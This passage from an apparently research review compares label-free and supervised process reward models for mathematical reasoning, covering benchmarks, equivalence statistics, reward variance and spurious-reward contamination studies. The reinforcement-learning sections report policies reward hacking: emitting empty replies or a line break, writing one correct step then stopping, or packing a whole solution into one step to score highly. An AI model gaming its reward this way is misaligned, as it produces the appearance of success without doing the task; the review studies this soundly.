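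| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Known answers and a 72B judge | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |

Training added 11.2 points to the judge's average, with the largest gains on the two Olympiad-level sets. Gadetsky and colleagues attribute the gains to joint scoring, which is plausible because training on separate scores would, in theory, leave the judge's ranking of the places unchanged. But a trained model can also smooth out noise in its teacher's judgments, so a version trained on separate scores would be a useful control.

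The judge is a weak baseline, however, because it has to mark every step without writing any reasoning. Zheng and colleagues had tested the same Qwen model with a prompt that let it write a critique first, and it averaged 50.5, about two points more than uPRM. Training seems to have made the model nearly as accurate without a critique as it was with one. This is still useful, because uPRM is much faster than a model that writes a critique of every solution.

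Gadetsky and colleagues give no ProcessBench scores for sPRM, so uPRM cannot be compared directly with it on the test where labels should matter most. The closest substitute is Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, which Zheng and colleagues trained on the human labels in the same dataset. It has half as many parameters as uPRM but scores 8.1 points higher on average, although its math-specialized base model probably accounts for some of the lead.

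The model trained on human labels leads uPRM on hard problems mainly because it rejects fewer error-free solutions. It accepts 87% of them on OlympiadBench and 86% on Omni-MATH, while uPRM accepts only 55% and 48%. Both models find the first error in about 35% of the flawed solutions on OlympiadBench, and uPRM is slightly ahead on Omni-MATH, with 34% against 30%.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared several sources of labels using one 7-billion-parameter backbone. Training on about 264,000 human-labelled solutions gave an average F1 of 56.5. Training on 860,000 solutions judged by a 72-billion-parameter model gave 46.5, and labelling the same solutions from known final answers gave 40.1. uPRM's 48.4 is respectable by these standards, given that it had no help from a larger model.

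Supervised models have since moved well ahead. Zhang and colleagues reached 73.5 by keeping only solutions where the larger model and the labels derived from final answers agreed on the location of the error. *GPRM* (2026) reports 74.3 for a model with 4 billion parameters and 75.8 for one with 14 billion, both trained on errors that a 235-billion-parameter model inserted and annotated. Gadetsky and colleagues concede that uPRM may trail the best supervised models on ProcessBench, but argue that selecting answers and training policies matter more in practice.

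### Choosing among eight answers

The best-of-8 selection test used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the policy and problems from MATH-500, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. uPRM averaged 60.1% and sPRM 60.0%. The eight other supervised models scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, and perfect selection would have reached 69.1%. By this measure uPRM does match its supervised counterpart, but with all ten models within 0.8 points, it is doubtful whether the test can distinguish them.

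The supervised models, sPRM, might also have done better with a different rule for combining step scores. Gadetsky and colleagues used the last step's score as the score of the whole answer. They compared this rule with multiplying all the step scores, but only for uPRM, where it gained a point with the smallest policy and made almost no difference with three others. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step works best for reward models trained on labels derived from final answers, while the product or the minimum works better for models trained on labels from people or a judge.

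This comparison also omits majority voting. Zhang and colleagues tested the same policy on seven sets of problems, where majority voting over eight answers averaged 66.2%. Of the reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, only their own Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B did better, at 67.6%. The one trained on PRM800K reached 64.9%.

uPRM was more clearly useful with small policies. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct averaged 14.6% with one answer per problem and 31.7% with 256 candidates. The best results came from a tree search, in which uPRM scores partial solutions and the search drops the weaker ones. It beat majority voting by 6.9 points with this policy and by 4.4 with a Qwen policy of 1.5 billion parameters. With larger policies, the tree search did worse and majority voting was hard to beat.

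A reward model with 14 billion parameters is probably far better at mathematics than a policy with one billion, so almost any judge of that size would produce some of this gain. The prompted judge would have been a good control, but Gadetsky and colleagues tested it only on ProcessBench.

### Reinforcement learning with three kinds of reward

The reinforcement learning experiments use PURE, a method from *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025). Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards for all the steps, so ten bland steps with scores of 0.5 earn 5.0, and a policy can gain more by writing harmless text than by solving the problem. PURE instead bases the reward on the lowest step score, because one bad step invalidates a derivation. A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 gets about 0.2. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training collapsed at step 25 with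 sums and stayed stable for over 200 steps with the minimum.

Gadetsky and colleagues trained three Qwen policies on the harder problems from MATH. The reward came from uPRM, from sPRM, or from the known final answers (a verifiable reward). In two further arms, the policy received the reward model's scores on every problem and the verifiable reward on 10% of them. Each arm had three runs with different random seeds. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the average over the three tests.

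| Policy | Reward | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verifiable | 74.1 | 34.2 | 34.8 | 47.7 | At the end |
| Qwen2.5-7B | sPRM | – | – | – | – | Collapsed too early |
| Qwen2.5-7B | sPRM + verifiable | 75.4 | 29.4 | 36.9 | 47.2 | Before collapse |
| Qwen2.5-7B | uPRM | 73.2 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 48.6 | Before collapse |
| Qwen2.5-7B | uPRM + verifiable | 73.2 | 35.8 | 35.7 | 48.2 | Before collapse |
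| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifiable | 80.1 | 35.9 | 41.8 | 52.6 | At the end |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | sPRM, with or without verifiable | – | – | – | – | Collapsed too early |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | uPRM | 82.9 | 37.9 | 42.1 | 54.3 | At the end |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | uPRM + verifiable | 82.1 | 36.3 | 43.8 | 54.1 | At the end |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Verifiable | 70.0 | 26.0 | 33.5 | 43.2 | At the end |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | sPRM | 74.7 | 27.8 | 35.0 | 45.8 | Before collapse |
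| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | sPRM + verifiable | 74.4 | 28.7 | 36.3 | 46.5 | Before collapse |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | uPRM | 73.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 | 47.3 | At the end |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | uPRM + verifiable | 74.3 | 31.5 | 35.8 | 47.2 | At the end |

"Before collapse" means that, in at least one run, the researchers tested the last model saved before reward hacking began. Training was planned for 532 iterations, and they saved the model every 50. Qwen2.5-7B began to hack uPRM around iteration 100, so its score may reflect less than a fifth of the planned training. Its result with sPRM and the verifiable reward covers only two runs, because the third collapsed before the first save.

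Testing the last good model is reasonable, because a developer could notice collapse without an answer key by watching for a sudden drop in answer length. But it makes sPRM look better than it would if every run had to finish. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the only policy with scores for both reward models when used without verifiable rewards, uPRM leads by 1.5 points. Its lead would be much larger if the models were compared at the end of training, since sPRM's policies had stopped answering the questions by then.

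uPRM also beats the verifiable reward with all three policies, by 0.9, 1.7 and 4.1 points. It may seem strange that a reward without access to the answers works better than one that checks them. One reason could be speed. Cheng and colleagues found that with step rewards, a policy needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy, so the policies with verifiable rewards may simply have had further to go. The smallest policy may also have learned from the judgments of a much larger model, which a comparison with the known answer does not provide.

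The earlier PURE experiments are a useful check because Cheng and colleagues used the same three policies, with verifiable rewards and with their own 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on PRM800K's human labels. The averages below cover the same three tests.

| Policy | Before training | Verifiable, Gadetsky | Verifiable, Cheng | uPRM | Human-labelled model, Cheng |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
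| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.5 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 48.6 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.6 | 52.6 | 52.7 | 54.3 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 38.1 | 43.2 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 46.0 |

Cheng and colleagues reported the best model saved during each run, which inflates their scores somewhat. Even so, uPRM's largest advantage over verifiable rewards shrinks from 4.1 points to 1.3, and the reward model trained on human labels scores higher with two of the three policies. uPRM did well in these experiments, but they do not show that human step labels are worse for reinforcement learning.

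A policy can also learn without labels or a separate reward model. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, sampled a group of solutions to each problem and rewarded each solution according to how many others reached the same final answer. They did not train the policy on the answer tokens, so it could not increase its reward simply by learning to repeat a popular answer. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 49.2% to 75.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.1% when the reward used known answers. The starting score differs from the one in the PURE experiments, so the final scores are not comparable with uPRM's. But for mathematics with definite answers, this baseline would need less compute than a reward model with 14 billion parameters.

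### Two ways of hacking the reward

sPRM failed quickly. Qwen2.5-7B started hacking it at around iteration 30 in one run, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B before iteration 50. The smaller mathematical policy lasted several hundred iterations. In each case, the policy ended up writing almost nothing, often just a line break, which sPRM gave a reward of about 0.65. In one run, the policy later switched to continuing the instructions in the prompt, for example by adding a remark about how to define variables.

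Cheng and colleagues had seen the same behaviour when policies trained with their own reward model learned to answer with "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday". In their explanation, a process reward model scores each step using only what came before, so it cannot detect that a harmless opening is the entire answer.

Both mathematical policies finished training on uPRM with no sign of reward hacking. Qwen2.5-7B learned a milder hack, which was to write one correct step and stop. When asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it stated that there are two cases and wrote both equations without solving them, and uPRM gave this response a reward of 0.99.

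The score is arguably right, because the step contains no mistake. The problem comes from using the minimum step score as the reward. If an opening step scores 0.99, adding more steps can only keep the reward the same or lower it, so the safe choice for a policy is to stop there. Even a perfect judge of single steps would have this problem. The hacking of sPRM is more worrying because it shows that the model gives fairly high scores to text with no mathematics in it.

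Adding verifiable rewards for 10% of the problems did not reliably help. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, sPRM collapsed earlier when these rewards were added. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the same share kept training stable and produced their best policies.

The difference in robustness may also depend on the settings. Gadetsky and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ in every run, while Cheng and colleagues halved it when the reward came only from a reward model. At the lower rate, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with their reward model, which had learned from human labels, didn't collapse until about step 270. With sPRM, training the same policy collapsed within 50 iterations. Keeping the settings equal is fair in one sense, but a developer using sPRM would surely have tried a lower rate after the first collapse.

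### Labels or training method

To find out which of the two differences made uPRM more robust, Gadetsky and colleagues used uPRM to label the steps of the PRM800K solutions, then trained a third reward model on those labels in the same supervised way as sPRM. If reinforcement learning had made uPRM robust, the third model should have failed like sPRM.

Qwen2.5-7B still found a way to hack the new reward model, but instead of giving empty answers, it wrote a complete solution as one very long step. In the paper's printed example, the policy solves an inequality correctly, checks the result and gives the right answer. This defeats the purpose of scoring steps, but it does far less damage to the answers. Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that the kind of hacking depends mainly on the labels rather than the training method.

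The experiment supports this conclusion for the empty answers, but it covers only one policy. The training method may still have some effect, because the policies hacked uPRM and its supervised copy differently. One stopped after the first step, and the other put everything into that step. Training a reward model on the human labels with reinforcement learning would complete the comparison.

It is still unclear why uPRM's labels help. They are not more accurate than the human ones. Measured against the human labels, uPRM correctly locates the error in only 33% of the flawed PRM800K solutions and accepts only 65% of the sound ones. Its strictness may be the reason. People have little cause to mark a harmless remark as wrong, so a model trained on their labels can learn to treat empty steps as safe. A model that often rejects correct steps may also give empty ones lower scores. Having both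 reward models score a few hundred empty or irrelevant answers would test this directly, without any reinforcement learning.

Another, simpler remedy needs no labels and rewards any solution that gives a final answer in the required format. Ye and colleagues add a reward of 1 for this, equal to the most the answer itself can earn. PURE has no such reward. Empty replies and solutions that stop after one step both lack a final answer, so the reward would discourage both. With it, training with sPRM might last much longer, and uPRM could lose much of its advantage in robustness.

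## What is held equal and what a match shows

These experiments all compare a reward model trained without labels with an alternative, but they differ in what they hold equal. The table lists the main experiments. "Settings" are choices such as the learning rate, the layer or the saved version of a model. The last column lists the supervision that still influenced the model trained without labels.

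| Comparison | Parameters | Backbone | Training examples | Number of labels | Training procedure | Choice of settings | Supervision that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Self-Taught Evaluators*, decoys and HelpSteer2 labels | Equal | Equal | Different | About 20,000 constructed, 10,000 rated | Equal | Some options compared on the test benchmark | Human feedback in the backbone; a second instruction-tuned model |
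| Wen and colleagues, ICM and gold or human labels | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal | Search settings chosen without validation labels | Task description; consistency rule, built from gold labels for TruthfulQA |
| Fan and colleagues, web text and Skywork | 7B against 3B and 8B | Different | Different | None against 26 million | Different | Highest of five test scores for every policy | Instruction-tuned backbone; filter for page quality |
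| Li and colleagues, 32B image head and GPT-4o | Unknown | Different | Different | Unknown | Different | Layer chosen on labelled pairs | Human descriptions of images; instruction-tuned backbone |
| Li and colleagues, 2B image head and RLAIF-V labels | Equal | Equal | Different | Equal | Equal when only the head learns | Recipe developed for captions | As for the 32B head |
| Gadetsky and colleagues, uPRM and sPRM | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal | Different | Largely shared; rule for combining step scores tested only on uPRM | Instruction-tuned backbone; written instructions for judging |
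| Gadetsky and colleagues, uPRM and published models | 14B against 7B and 8B | Different | Mostly different | Different | Different | Separate | As for the comparison with sPRM |

### Which question each comparison answers

The ICM experiments come closest to showing whether supervised labels add anything, because both models were trained on the same examples and differ only in where the labels came from. uPRM and sPRM also used the same examples, but their training methods differed. The 2B image heads were trained on the same number of pairs, but not the same pairs, so that experiment compares two datasets.

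A developer deciding what to pay for needs a different design, in which the same budget is spent on each method in the way that suits it best. The comparison of 5,000 ICM labels with 512 human labels has this design. How much an unsupervised method saves also depends on which labels already exist. Training uPRM took ten processor-hours more than training sPRM, which Gadetsky and colleagues call negligible beside the effort of expert labelling. But the PRM800K step labels are already public, so uPRM saves no labelling effort on competition mathematics. It would save effort in a subject that has no step labels, but all of their tests are in mathematics.

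The comparisons with Skywork and GPT-4o, like those on a leaderboard, help someone choose a finished model. They can't isolate the effect of labels, because the models also differ in backbone, data and tuning.

### Equal size and equal labels

Parameter count largely determines the resources needed to run a reward model, which matters to anyone with limited memory, but it is a poor guide to quality. In the RewardBench 2 list that Fan and colleagues used for models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, Skywork's Llama 3B scores 74.7. Another supervised model with 3 billion parameters, built on OpenLLaMA, scores 25.0, the score expected from guessing. A claim that an unsupervised model matches a supervised model of the same size could therefore describe any score between those two.

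Holding everything except the labels equal is much better, but it can still understate supervision. Conditions that suit the unsupervised method may keep the supervised one from making full use of its labels:

- A prompt has limited room. When Wen and colleagues put labelled Alpaca examples into a prompt, only about 160 fitted, so further labels would have made no difference. Canavan and colleagues also use a prompt with correct labels as their ceiling, although fine-tuning on those labels might do better.
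- The training set may be small. A comparison at 2,000 labels leaves out the gain that Shrivastava and colleagues got from gold labels on the full training sets.
- The trainable part may be small. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, RLAIF-V's labels led to clearly higher accuracy when the language model could learn too than when only a linear head did.

A supervised score under equal conditions is closer to a lower bound on the best performance possible with the labels than to an estimate of it.

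### Showing that two results are equal

A test that finds no significant difference between two reward models may have too few problems to detect one. With ten problems, almost any two reward models would show no significant difference.

To claim a match, researchers need to state a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore, and then show that the data rule out anything larger. They usually calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check that all of it lies within the margin. The level is 90% because the method amounts to two tests at 5%, one for each direction. If they claim only that the unsupervised model is no worse, just the lower end of the interval has to lie within the margin. They need to set the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards they could choose one that fits.

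On the 500 problems of MATH-500, uPRM selected a correct answer 86.5% of the time. The standard error of that figure is

√(0.865 × 0.135 / 500) = 0.015, or about 1.5 points

The standard error of the difference between two independent results at this level is √2 times that of a single result, or about 2.2 points. sPRM scored 86.3%, so the difference is 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −3.4 to +3.8. These scores alone cannot rule out that sPRM is three points better.

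Pairing the results by problem narrows the interval. If both reward models choose among the same eight answers to each problem, most problems tell us nothing about the difference, because both models succeed or both fail. Only the disagreements count. If b is the number of problems that only one model gets right and c the number that only the other does, then

standard error of the difference ≈ √(b + c) / n

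If b is 16 and c is 15, the difference is still 0.2 points, or one problem in 500, but the standard error is now 1.1 points and the interval runs from −1.6 to +2.0. That would support a match within a margin of three points, but not within one.

The 31 disagreements are hypothetical, but the published scores limit how many there could be. Perfect selection would solve 91.5% of the problems, so uPRM fails to select an available right answer on 5.0% of all problems and sPRM on 5.2%. Their results can therefore differ on at most 10.2% of problems, or 51, which would give a standard error of 1.4 points. Pairing the results by problem would cut the standard error by at least a third, and requires only keeping the result for each problem.

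Showing that two reward models match to within a small margin takes a large test set. If two equally good models disagreed on 6% of problems, a test would need about 5,100 problems, roughly ten times as many as MATH-500 has, for an 80% chance of showing that they are within one percentage point of each other.

The next table applies the unpaired calculation to some published matches. A positive difference favours the model trained without preference or correctness labels.

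| Comparison | Test examples | Difference in points | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM and gold labels, GSM8K | 2,971 | −1.1 | −2.9 to +0.7 |
| ICM and gold labels, TruthfulQA | 1,000 | −1.1 | −3.2 to +1.0 |
| ICM and single human labels, Alpaca | 933 | +2.5 | −1.1 to +6.1 |
| Web-text Qwen 7B and Skywork 8B as rewards, GSM8K, 8B policy | 1,319 | +0.4 | −1.7 to +2.5 |
| 32B image head and GPT-4o, Multimodal RewardBench | 4,711 | +0.5 | −1.0 to +2.0 |
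| uPRM and sPRM, MATH-500 | 500 | +0.2 | −3.4 to +3.8 |

Pairing would probably narrow these intervals. But GSM8K and TruthfulQA contain several examples per question, so they are less informative than their size suggests.

On Alpaca, the data support the claim that ICM is at most about 1.1 points worse than single human labels. On GSM8K, they are compatible with ICM being almost three points worse than gold labels. The image head's tie with GPT-4o has the tightest bounds because its test is the largest. More data could still break that tie, but Li and colleagues estimated that separating the two at two standard errors would take about 61,000 pairs, 13 times the number released. It would take that many because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

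The margin for a match has to be narrower than the benefit of reward training. On GSM8K with the 8B policy, the best Skywork reward model finished only 0.5 points above the untrained control, which has a random scoring head. With a one-point margin, that control could count as a match for Skywork.

These intervals also apply only to the particular trained models tested. A claim about a method has to account for variation between training runs, which cannot be measured by adding test problems. Wen and colleagues report averages over three runs for ICM. In the best-of-8 test of uPRM, the three random seeds appear to repeat the sampling of answers but not the training of the reward model, so the test cannot show whether a second uPRM, trained the same way, would do as well.

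### Tests that cannot separate reward models

All ten reward models in that best-of-8 test finished within 0.8 points of one another. Two of the supervised ones, Math-Shepherd and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, are 42 points apart on ProcessBench, but here they scored 60.4% and 60.6%. Finding errors may matter less for selection than expected, but a test that shrinks such a large gap to 0.2 points is little use for measuring smaller ones. The noise is also larger than the 0.8-point range, since uPRM's score on Minerva Math alone varied by 2.2 points across seeds.

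Drug trials have the same problem when they compare a new drug with an established one. The two can tie because both work or because neither does, so some trials add a placebo group. In a best-of-8 test, picking one of the eight answers at random serves as the placebo. A reward model also has to beat majority voting, which takes little extra compute.

For this policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Gadetsky and colleagues report the accuracy of perfect selection (69.1%) but not that of single answers or majority voting. The missing figures could considerably change what the tie means. If single answers were right 52% of the time, uPRM's 60.1% would be 47% of the way from random to perfect selection, and all ten tied reward models would be useful. If single answers were right 58% of the time, uPRM would be only 19% of the way, and all ten would be doing rather little. Majority voting might beat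 all ten, since it beat most of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter reward models that Zhang and colleagues tried with the same policy.

Taking the two figures from another paper would be risky, because differences in how answers are sampled and graded can easily change a score by more than 0.8 points. It would also be unnecessary, since anyone with the eight stored answers to each problem can calculate both figures without running a model again.

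A test can also fail to separate models because it is too easy. Li and colleagues trained image heads with 540 combinations of learning rate, loss temperature and weight decay. Every head ranked at least 99.5% of pairs correctly on data like its training data, so those scores gave almost no basis for choosing among them. Using a different kind of data to choose changed the benchmark score by only 0.03 points, which suggests that the settings themselves mattered little in this case.

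### Accuracy and usefulness for training

Selection and reinforcement learning use a reward model's scores differently, so two reward models that perform equally well in one may not do so in the other. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical reason for this.

Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that a reward model puts in the right order, regardless of the gap between their scores. In reinforcement learning, the size of that gap determines how strongly each answer pushes the policy. Suppose a policy solves every problem half the time. One reward model always scores right answers 0.51 and wrong answers 0.49. Another scores them 0.9 and 0.1, but swaps the two scores on a fifth of the problems. The average push towards right answers is proportional to 0.02 with the first model and to 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48 with the second.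 At first, the policy improves about 24 times as fast with the less accurate reward model.

Razin and colleagues measure the gaps by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over answers that the policy is likely to write. In the example it is 0.0001 for the accurate model and 0.16 for the other. They prove that the time a policy needs to raise its expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

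(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. The bound holds for both the true reward and the reward model's score.

For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one that trains it quickly because it scores one good answer far above everything else. The best reward model also depends on the policy. A high score for one good answer helps a policy that sometimes produces that answer, but does almost nothing for one that hardly ever does. The proofs of both results assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer.

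The argument fits some algorithms better than others. GRPO rescales the scores in each group, so in the example it would treat 0.51 and 0.49 just like 0.9 and 0.1. Razin and colleagues ran their main experiments with RLOO, which compares each score with the mean of the others in its group but does not rescale. Gadetsky and colleagues also used RLOO for their policies, while Fan and colleagues used GRPO. Razin and colleagues also tried GRPO and report that the implications of their theory hold with it.

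For their main experiment, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of true human preferences and trained five reward models to imitate it. The training pairs came partly from the policy, Pythia-2.8B, and partly from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by other models. A sixth reward model ranked answers as ArmoRM did but with much smaller gaps between their scores. They put all the scores on a common scale before measuring the variance. The table omits two of the five imitations, whose values mostly fall between those shown.

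| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Imitation, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Imitation, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM's ranking with small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

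The perfectly accurate model with small gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models. During the first couple of passes through the data, an imitation of ArmoRM worked better than ArmoRM itself. After one pass on UltraFeedback, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy. The correlation was strongest, at 0.94, with the average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, because the researchers deliberately made one of the few reward models accurate but slow to raise the true reward. They note that the relationship can differ with other reward models.

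Two of the imitations show how a benchmark tie can mislead. One was trained with half its pairs from the policy, the other with none. They are only 0.4 points apart on UltraFeedback's answers, which serve as an ordinary benchmark. On the policy's own answers, which are the ones that matter in training, the first is 5.3 points more accurate, and its scores have 1.8 times the variance.

Accuracy still matters, especially in longer training. The true reward levelled off sooner with the imitations than with ArmoRM, and it could fall as the policy learned to exploit the imitations' mistakes. Razin and colleagues also tested four public reward models on several policies. The least accurate, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance with every policy. Its own score also rose the most during training, but the true reward did not rise to match.

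Gadetsky and colleagues cite this work in defence of uPRM, which trails the best supervised models at finding errors. According to the theory, a less accurate reward model can train a policy better than a more accurate one. Whether this explains uPRM's results depends on how widely uPRM's and sPRM's scores vary over the policies' own solutions. Gadetsky and colleagues do not report this variation, although measuring it would take only one scoring run with each model.

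## When a comparison on reasoning tasks is fair

Researchers usually test these methods on mathematics because a program can check the final answers without a judge. But some policies get better at mathematics under almost any reward, and the test problems may have been in their pretraining text. Either of these can make a poor reward model look as good as a supervised one.

### Rewards that carry no information

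In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing rewards based on the known answers with progressively worse ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The most frequent of 64 answers the policy gave before training | 27.1 |
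| Incorrect | The most frequent answer, using only problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer written inside a box | 13.8 |

Majority voting provides 5.7 of the 7.7 points that known answers add over the coin toss, or 74% of the benefit. Without the coin toss as a baseline, it would seem to provide 93%.

The random and incorrect rewards rarely worked on other model families. Llama 3 and OLMo2 policies mostly stayed the same or got worse. On AIME 2025, a contest held after the models' training data cutoff, rewards based on known answers had a clear advantage even with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the other rewards changed its accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

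A coin toss rewards right and wrong answers equally often, but Shao and colleagues think its effects don't cancel out because of clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of an update. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 has a cap of 0.6. Above the cap, random rewards can still lower the probability but can't raise it further. A token with a probability of 0.85 has a cap of 1.02, which it can never reach, so the cap never limits it, and over many updates the policy does more of what it already tended to do.

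Before training with spurious rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. The training raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

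### Problems the model had seen before

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected a simpler cause, memorization. They gave models the first 60% of each test problem and had them complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text word for word for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%.

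| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table shows the share of problems completed word for word. The difference between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 is hard to explain except by contamination, since the two contests are of the same kind.

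Wu and colleagues then generated new problems, called RandomCalculation, by combining numbers at random into long arithmetic expressions. Exact answers have many decimals, so the reward gives partial credit for coming close:

reward = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here, a is the policy's answer and b is the correct one. The actual formula adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid division by zero. If the correct answer is 50, an answer of 50.4 earns about 0.80. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained policy. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on expressions with five steps and smaller gains on those with ten. Rewarding wrong answers ruined the policy quickly.

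This experiment removes contamination, but it also changes the task. Long decimal arithmetic has little in common with competition problems, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. Shao and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in well-known problems, which memorised answers can't explain. The model may have memorised many answers and also learned how such problems are usually solved.

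Evidence of recall also appears inside the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li et al., 2026) found that training with wrong rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B more confident in the correct MATH-500 answers, while its predictions of the full text got worse. In Llama, both got worse. The paper traced the recall to a few middle layers and could strengthen or suppress it by scaling particular neurons. Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of contamination, so switching to the next generation of Qwen does not solve the problem.

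### Later tests of the explanations

Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they name clipping as the mechanism and add that gains from random rewards on Qwen may not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had already disputed the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculated that clipping has far too little effect to guide the training, because it applied to at most 0.2% of tokens. In their runs, accuracy often rose with clipping switched off, whereas Shao and colleagues had seen the gain only with clipping on. They also trained a Llama model that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the unclipped run broke down. The effect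 is therefore not limited to Qwen, but this is weak evidence against contamination as the explanation, since Chen and colleagues note that this Llama's base model and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500.

Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a strong policy. If c of the 16 answers to a problem are right, the expected damage is c(16 − c)/16, which is 4 when half are right and 1.75 when 14 are. But this damage equals the signal that correct rewards would have provided, so on average random rewards destroy all of that signal. The formula explains why training is steadier for strong policies, but not why they improve.

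The most informative test so far is *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), in which Mao, Yu and colleagues trained saved versions of OLMo-2 on newly generated word problems, so the model could not have memorised the answers. For the version from the end of general pretraining, rewards based on known answers raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by only 4.3. The next version had also been trained on a small amount of more selective, task-focused text, and random rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5%.

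That average hides large differences between runs. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four contributed little. Across twelve versions from this later stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. A single run with a random reward could therefore show a large gain, a large loss, or little change.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the word problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, but no run went above 23% without the instruction. Much of the policy's gain from random rewards may therefore come from using skills it already has better.

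Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards in *Checking the Checkers* and consider the cause still unsettled, partly because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping. The size of the effect matters more than its cause when comparing reward models. A method can look successful with Qwen2.5 on MATH-500 even if its reward contains no information.

### Which comparisons rest on Qwen2.5

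| Comparison | Backbone of the unsupervised reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys against labels | Llama 3 | None |
| ICM against gold or human labels | Llama 3.1 and Claude | Claude 4 Sonnet, in the reinforcement learning test |
| Web text against Skywork, reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama, 3B and 8B |
| uPRM, finding errors | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | None |
| uPRM, best-of-8 | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct |
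| uPRM, reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Three Qwen2.5 models |
| Image heads | Mainly Qwen3-VL | Qwen3-VL |

The uPRM experiments are the most vulnerable to contamination, because the reward model and all the policies in reinforcement learning come from the same family, and one of the three tests is MATH-500. But contamination probably does not explain uPRM's lead over the verifiable reward, since the lead was on average larger on Minerva Math, whose problems Qwen2.5 could hardly reproduce from memory. Adding a random reward would be useful, because Gadetsky and colleagues do not show how much these policies would have improved even with an uninformative reward.

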